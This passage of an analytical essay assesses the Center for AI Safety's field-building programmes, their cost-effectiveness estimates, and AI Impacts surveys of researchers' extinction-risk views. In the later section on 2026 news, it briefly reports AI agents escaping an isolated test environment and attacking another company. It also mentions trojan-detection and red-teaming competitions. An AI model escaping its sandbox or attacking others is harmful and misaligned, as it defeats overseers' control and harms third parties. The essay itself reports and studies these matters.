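If the later shift were half as large, the competition would produce at least 13 QARYs, or about 200 per $1 million, which is hardly better than funding the scientist. With no later shift, the estimate would count only work done during the competition, when every entrant was by definition working on trojans. People who already spent half their time on trojans also had less room to improve by CAIS's measure.

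The result also depends on CAIS's view that trojans are ten times as relevant as robustness. Someone who considered them equally relevant would calculate a starting average of 0.55 and a rise of 0.009, less than a tenth of the published rise. The modellers also estimated the effect of a hypothetical prize for power-averseness, with $15,000 less in awards than the Trojan competition and the same 2% of research changing topic. Because they gave power-averseness a relevance of 100, the prize came to 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the real competition.

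### The workshop and its existential-risk awards

CAIS's estimate for the workshop comes closest to addressing the effect of discussing catastrophe. The modellers noted that authors could win prize money for adding an existential-risk analysis to their papers. They thought it "plausible" that the prizes, together with the usual influence of taking part in a workshop, slightly shifted what those researchers would study later.

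This is a reasonable guess, but the modellers did not compare researchers who wrote an analysis with those who did not. They also combined the effect of the awards with the effect of everything else at a workshop, such as meeting a future collaborator. The estimate would be just as high if the analyses had no effect and the poster sessions caused the whole shift.

Much of the benefit may have nothing to do with the prizes, because the modellers counted as an attendee anyone who followed at least one complete presentation. Rerunning the code gives an average of about 590 participants, including those who submitted papers, and about 0.6 QARYs for each. The modellers didn't expect researchers to do significantly more relevant work while preparing their submissions, so nearly all of the 360 QARYs depend on what participants did afterwards. Halving the assumed shift in their research would reduce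 the total to about 180 QARYs, and removing it would leave almost none.

The modellers also estimated the value of a cheaper workshop with $75,000 less in awards. It would cost $35,000 and still produce 250 QARYs. The difference is the value of the extra award money:

(360 − 250) / 0.075 ≈ 1,500 QARYs per $1 million

The cheaper workshop produces about 7,000 per $1 million. Three-quarters of the award money therefore produces less than a third of the benefit, though that share still looks far better than the scientist baseline.

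The modellers used award money only to predict how many people would enter. In the model, each potential entrant considers the expected award, which is the total divided by the number of participants. A larger total attracts more people until the expected award is too low to attract anyone else. The modellers did not assume that a researcher who could win more would think harder about existential risk or become more concerned about it.

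They set the relation between money and participants "very informally" and advised readers to be sceptical of it. They also did not distinguish the $50,000 for existential-risk analyses from the $50,000 for the best papers, so CAIS could learn from the estimate that it might have offered too much money, but not which prize to cut.

### Students and the summer course

The companion analysis of student programmes was less flattering to CAIS.

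| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS's student scholarships | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| A student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for selected high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

CAIS's summer course did worse than either baseline. The modellers attributed this largely to their assumption that the course would only slightly change the relevance of students' later research. That assumption is consistent with the survey of graduates. Nine in ten had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, so they may have been heading for safety research anyway.

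The course also lost most of its estimated value because most undergraduates would not do professional research for years. The modellers credited it with 340 QARYs before the time discount and the other adjustments over a career, but only 6.4 afterwards. Someone who thought safety research was becoming 20% more valuable every year would rate the course much higher. They would consider 0.23 research years eight years from now as good as one today, whereas the modellers would want about six. The choice between teaching students and recruiting established researchers therefore depends partly on how urgent the research is.

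The scholarships did much better, partly because they cost little. They go to students who have arranged to do ML safety research with a mentor, so the money supports a specific project. But some students would probably have done the project without a scholarship, and the modellers again had to guess how many.

The Atlas estimate deserves particular caution. The fellowship's main organisers were too busy to discuss the assumptions, so the modellers leaned towards optimistic ones where they were unsure. They also counted only the fellowship's effect on technical AI safety research, although it had wider aims.

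### Readers' questions and CAIS's replies

One reader asked how the modellers had estimated the number of people that the social and the workshop "converted". The modellers replied that they had asked people with direct experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after. They had combined these answers with CAIS's judgements of relevance, and admitted that the process was far from perfect.

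They also argued that the comparison between programmes did not depend much on conversions, because the programmes' assumed effects on research differed only by a factor of about two, while cost per participant differed by a factor of 20 and scientist-equivalence by a factor of seven. The reader objected that the comparison would obviously change if a workshop converted a hundred times as many people as a social. The objection seems right, since the similarity between the programmes' effects was itself a guess. The published figures put the social about nine times ahead of the workshop, so the workshop would overtake it if the social's real effect were less than a ninth of the assumed one.

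Other readers asked where the weights came from. CAIS defended valuing a scientist at ten times a new PhD graduate by saying that scientists' jobs are hard to get and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. These reasons are sensible, but citations measure influence on other researchers, which does not necessarily make anyone safer. One reader looked in the code for the baseline scientist's tenfold ability and found only values of one. The reader who reran the code got 21 QARYs for the Trojan competition, not the published 26.

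Most of these problems were found because CAIS had published the code. The modellers wanted others to be able to challenge their assumptions, and invited people who disagreed to build their own models. A commenter later used the 20% discount to make a rough estimate for AI Safety Camp, a programme for new safety researchers. At that rate, ten consecutive years of work counted as about 4.5. The commenter estimated that the camp produced roughly 75 QARYs per $1 million, but thought this was probably too high.

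The modellers tested how their results changed under different values for less controversial assumptions, such as wages and the mix of professors and students. The estimates for the competition and the workshop were fairly stable on a logarithmic scale, where even a doubling can look small. The estimate for the social was less stable because its budget was so small that higher labour costs could leave nothing for the event itself. Different views about the relevance of research topics could change any of the results more than a thousandfold.

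*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* describes its assumptions as "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone", and notes that its models may leave out important factors, including diffuse effects. This could make the estimates too low, since the founders had placed much of their hope in such effects. For example, if the workshop made existential risk a more respectable subject among people who never attended, the estimates would not include that benefit.

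### Tracking people before and after

In a footnote, the modellers wrote that asking practitioners for their beliefs was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. In reply to a reader, they said they would also want to survey participants before and after future programmes, and that the results might contradict their current numbers.

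The workshop authors' research records would have been fairly easy to collect, since their names and papers were public. An evaluator could have compared the share of their papers on topics such as trojans and robustness in the two years before the workshop and the two years after. The control group could have been researchers with similar records who submitted to another NeurIPS workshop. But a shift as small as the assumed 2% would have been very difficult to detect among the people who wrote the 133 papers, because their research changes from year to year for many other reasons.

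It is unclear whether CAIS ever carried out such a comparison or the surveys. One commenter asked whether CAIS had changed its programmes because of the models and whether it still relied on them, but apparently got no answer.

Some evidence for field-building in general comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a staff member cites surveys and many conversations suggesting that earlier programmes had "large and predictable effects" on people now working on AI safety. Such surveys can identify programmes that mattered to people who stayed in the field, but they are less useful for estimating an average effect because they leave out people who went to an event and then returned to their old research.

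### What CAIS kept and what it dropped

CAIS's later choices agree with the models in some cases and not in others.

| Programme | QARYs per $1 million | What CAIS did |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | 29,000 | Helped to organise one at NeurIPS 2023 |
| NeurIPS workshop | 3,300 | Lists the 2022 workshop among its past projects |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 390 | Ran a second competition in 2023 |
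| Student scholarships | 340 | Lists them among its current resources for students |
| ML Safety Scholars | 19 | Had already replaced it with shorter courses |

CAIS gave something like a reason only in the case of the summer course. The companion analysis says that the course was discontinued and that CAIS expected its successor, Intro to ML Safety, to be more cost-effective.

CAIS repeated the Trojan competition even though the competition had the lowest estimate of the three professional programmes, but CAIS may have decided to repeat it before it had the results. The second competition was also on a different subject. The Center for AI Safety's *Starter Kit for TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* was for work on large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and covered red teaming as well as trojans. An estimate based on image classifiers might not apply to the second competition, since CAIS could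 reasonably have thought attacks on language models were more relevant to future systems.

Some of the projects that CAIS continued or started have no published estimate in QARYs, including the free computing cluster for safety researchers. The cluster works differently from a prize or a course because it helps people who have already chosen a safety project do more than they could otherwise afford.

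The Center for AI Safety also offers more for people outside ML than it did in 2022. The textbook and its online course are active, while the fellowship for philosophers has ended. CAIS also runs a three-month AI Fellowship, whose fellows study how advanced AI affects society and which institutions and policies could help societies respond. CAIS had already addressed the general public with the Statement on AI Risk.

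These projects suggest a turn towards policy and public communication. CAIS does not explain this turn in its list, where it gives only the general aims of supporting existing researchers, making it easier for newcomers to join, and looking at the social effects of AI from new perspectives. The list is undated and still includes SafeBench among the active projects, although CAIS announced the winners in April 2025, so it shows the kinds of work CAIS has taken on more reliably than what it is currently running.

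QARYs would be a poor measure of the newer work because they assign no value to the labour of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. A fellow whose advice led to a good law would add no QARYs unless the law also produced more technical research. The modellers recognised this limitation and suggested setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other benefits.

CAIS also developed a different kind of benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, for which it invited people to submit questions that would stump current AI systems, so that researchers could better measure the systems' abilities. Contributors didn't have to explain how their questions related to safety, let alone existential risk.

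## How concern changed among researchers who were not in the programme

None of CAIS's programmes had a comparison group, but surveys of other ML researchers can partly substitute for one. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has asked people who publish at leading AI venues nearly the same questions in four rounds since 2016. Respondents' support for safety research rose mostly before CAIS existed. Their estimates of extinction risk stayed roughly level through the release of ChatGPT and were slightly higher by the end of 2024.

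### Whom AI Impacts asked, and what

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, another large ML conference. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. According to its methods *FAQ*, 15% of those contacted in 2023 took part, and the rate in 2016 was somewhat higher.

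The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that 10% of 19,874 invitations received a reply.

Two of the questions are about catastrophe. In the older one, respondents imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

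Grace (2022) explained in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that AI Impacts added a more explicit question in 2022 because it was not clear how bad an outcome respondents had in mind. The question is how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents get a version about people's inability to control AI, and since 2023 others have received one about the next hundred years.

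| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Median chance of extinction or similar (general version) | Not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Share who want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

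*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for the first three rounds. The 2024 figures are from Portfolio, which reports answers to the explicit extinction question but not to the older one.

### Support for safety research rose first

The largest change in the table is the rise in support for safety research from 49% to 68%. AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey from 12 June to 3 August, before ChatGPT existed and months before the workshop. Hendrycks and Mazeika were only just proposing the x-risk sheet at the time. Of the programme's main parts, only the 2021 agenda had been available long enough to have had much influence.

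An earlier survey makes even that unlikely. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of ML researchers surveyed in 2019 already wanted AI safety to have more priority. The comparison is loose, because the 2019 survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust and trustworthy, which is easier to favour than AI Impacts' description of it as research that mainly aims to minimise risks. Still, most of the rise seems to have happened by 2019, two years before Hendrycks and his colleagues published their agenda.

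When the founders decided to keep existential risk out of the agenda, they relied on personal impressions of their audience. The 2019 survey fits their guess fairly well. Grace and colleagues report that its median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%, in answer to a question much like AI Impacts' own. Researchers were evidently well disposed towards safety as a subject, but the typical researcher considered a catastrophe very unlikely. Those who gave low estimates may still have been willing to listen to arguments about existential risk.

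By 2022, before CAIS had done much to reach AI researchers, a large minority of them already took the risk of catastrophe seriously. In that year's AI Impacts survey, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, though another 25% gave it no chance. In a separate 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues also describe, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

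### What happened after ChatGPT

AI Impacts ran its next survey in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT and five months after the Statement on AI Risk. Researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than the 2022 respondents had, but their answers to the older question were, if anything, less worried. The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The mean chance of an extremely good outcome also fell slightly, so opinion had moved towards the middle. The median answer to the general extinction question remained 5%.

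The wider choice of venues probably does not explain the fall, because authors from the new and old venues gave similar answers. ChatGPT did not produce a clear rise in researchers' estimates of extinction risk within a year of its release.

The median answer to the general extinction question then doubled, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median jumped because people give round numbers. In 2023, 47% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, so the median was just below that group, at 5%. Once a few more people in every hundred answer 10% or more, the median becomes 10%. Grace had noticed in 2022 that the median was close to the divide between these two answers.

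All three versions of the question together give a similar picture. According to Portfolio, 51% of respondents in 2024 put the chance at 10% or more. Weighting the 2023 versions by their numbers of respondents gives

(1,321 × 47% + 661 × 51% + 655 × 41%) / 2,637 ≈ 47%

That is a rise of about four points. Chance alone would seldom produce it in samples this large, but a different mix of the three versions in 2024 could account for some of it.

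Researchers' opinions about how fast AI should progress changed even less clearly. In 2023, 39% said faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% said slower progress would. In 2024, 34% gave each answer. Support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%, so some who already wanted a slowdown apparently came to want a sharper one.

AI Impacts also asked about Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents in 2022 and 2023 considered this problem more important than respondents in 2016 had. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. CAIS needed researchers to change what they worked on, and most evidently don't do that just because they agree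 a problem matters.

### How wording affects the answers

In the same 2023 survey, respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a mean chance of 9%, while those who were asked the general extinction question gave a mean of 16.2%. This seven-point gap is larger than any change in the mean from one survey round to the next. It may be partly because respondents to the older question, about extremely bad outcomes, had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for the worst one.

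In 2022 the median chance given for extinction from people's failure to control AI was 10%, while the median for extinction from AI for any reason was 5%. Nobody could consistently believe both, because the second risk includes the first. Grace attributed the result to different people answering the two versions of the question and to the median falling near the divide in the answers.

In another survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers could describe their main concern in their own words, and the question didn't mention extinction. Only 3% named existential risk, Portfolio reports. The two results are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, nearly twice the share who thought so about a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe.

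Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a more basic objection from critics, that asking researchers for a probability of extinction inflates their apparent concern. The critics may be right about how concerned researchers are, but the objection matters less for changes over time. AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical, and if a question inflates every round by the same amount, the differences between rounds stay the same. The objection matters a great deal when comparing participants in a CAIS programme with AI Impacts' respondents, because both groups would have to answer exactly the same question.

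### How the choice of respondents affects them

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that worried people were not heavily overrepresented in its 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of machines more intelligent than people also gave a median 5% chance of extinction. The remaining biases partly offset each other. Women were less likely than men to take part and expected fewer extreme outcomes, while people who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part but gave higher estimates of the risk.

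This evidence is about the level of concern in one year. A comparison between years depends on whether the bias stayed the same, and the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the last two rounds. Suppose that opinion had not changed at all, and 47% of researchers still put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. If 10.8% of this group answered the survey in 2024 and 9.2% of the others did, the share among respondents would be

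(0.47 × 10.8) / (0.47 × 10.8 + 0.53 × 9.2) ≈ 51%

A difference in response rates of less than two points would therefore be enough to produce the entire rise. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but a four-point rise is too small to rule it out. There is also a possible bias in the other direction. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less at these venues than they used to, and several of the most worried people have worked at such companies.

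AI Impacts also surveys a new sample of authors each time, so average concern can rise without anyone changing their mind. Many people enter ML every year, and a newcomer who read about extinction risk as a student may replace a retired professor who never took it seriously.

### The Statement on AI Risk and the reasons people gave

CAIS itself organised the best-known display of concern, the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023. Hundreds of people signed it, not all of them academics. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories.

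The signatures show that worry about extinction had become respectable enough for prominent people to express in public, but they are a poor measure of how common that worry was. Nobody could sign against the statement, and even if every signatory had been an ML researcher, they would have made up at most about a twentieth of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts wrote to that autumn. The signatures also don't show when people became worried or how worried they were, since someone who put the risk at 1% could sign as honestly as someone who put it at 50%.

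Two signatories who changed their minds, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have explained why. Both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Bengio said in a TED talk that researchers had expected AI to take "decades or centuries" but that it might now take only a few years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton gave much the same reason when he left Google in May 2023, saying he no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were decades away.

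Neither reason involves courses, prizes or questionnaires. The speed of progress is enough to explain why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds, and CAIS never had to win over researchers like them with a $2,000 prize. Still, people don't always know what changed their minds, and a respected colleague who raises the subject at the right moment may influence them more than they remember.

The typical researcher does not seem to have reacted as Bengio and Hinton did to the discovery that powerful AI might come much sooner than they had thought. AI Impacts' respondents made the same discovery between 2022 and 2023, but their median estimate of extinction risk did not change.

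By 2026 researchers had more reasons for concern that were unrelated to field-building. In July, AI agents at OpenAI got out of an isolated test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had been a judge for CAIS's cancelled benchmark prize, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly and very soon.

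There is little evidence yet of how these events affected researchers in general. The technology site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 41% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome within a hundred years. The two results are hard to compare because "catastrophe" is a broader term and, with only 103 respondents, the Cybernews figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. Anyone who surveys past participants in CAIS's programmes now will have trouble separating the programmes' influence from the effect of the summer's news.

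### Participants and everyone else

An evaluator would have to subtract the rise in concern among researchers outside the programme before crediting CAIS with a rise among participants. Selection might explain the remaining difference too. People who choose to spend a summer on AI safety probably follow AI news more closely than their colleagues, so the same events could raise their concern more.

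A recent survey shows how unusual such people can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a public event at Harvard, using a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. Before the event, their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. They were members of the public, not ML researchers, and the question differed slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend an event about existential risk.

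The subtraction assumes that the programme had no effect on people outside it, so it would understate CAIS's success if CAIS caused some of the rise in concern among them. CAIS hoped to change the culture of the whole field, and the Statement on AI Risk reached researchers who had never heard of the workshop. However, the real changes outside the programme were small, which limits the possible understatement, at least up to the end of 2024.

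Real data exist for only some of the figures that the subtraction requires:

| Figure required | Real data |
|---|---|
| Participants, before | Apparently none for the course, the workshop or the competitions |
| Participants, after | Estimates by 63 graduates of ML Safety Scholars in 2022, who also recalled how their views had changed |
| Non-participants, before | AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and summer 2022 |
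| Non-participants, after | AI Impacts' surveys of October 2023 and December 2024 |

The available figures are hard to compare because the graduates were mostly undergraduates, while AI Impacts surveyed published researchers. Its respondents would be a much better comparison for the people who wrote the 133 workshop posters, but nobody seems to have asked the poster writers for their estimates.

The organisers could easily have copied the extinction question from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which closed less than two months before the workshop's submission deadline, onto the submission form. They could then have emailed the question to the same authors in October 2023, when AI Impacts was asking it of thousands of their colleagues.
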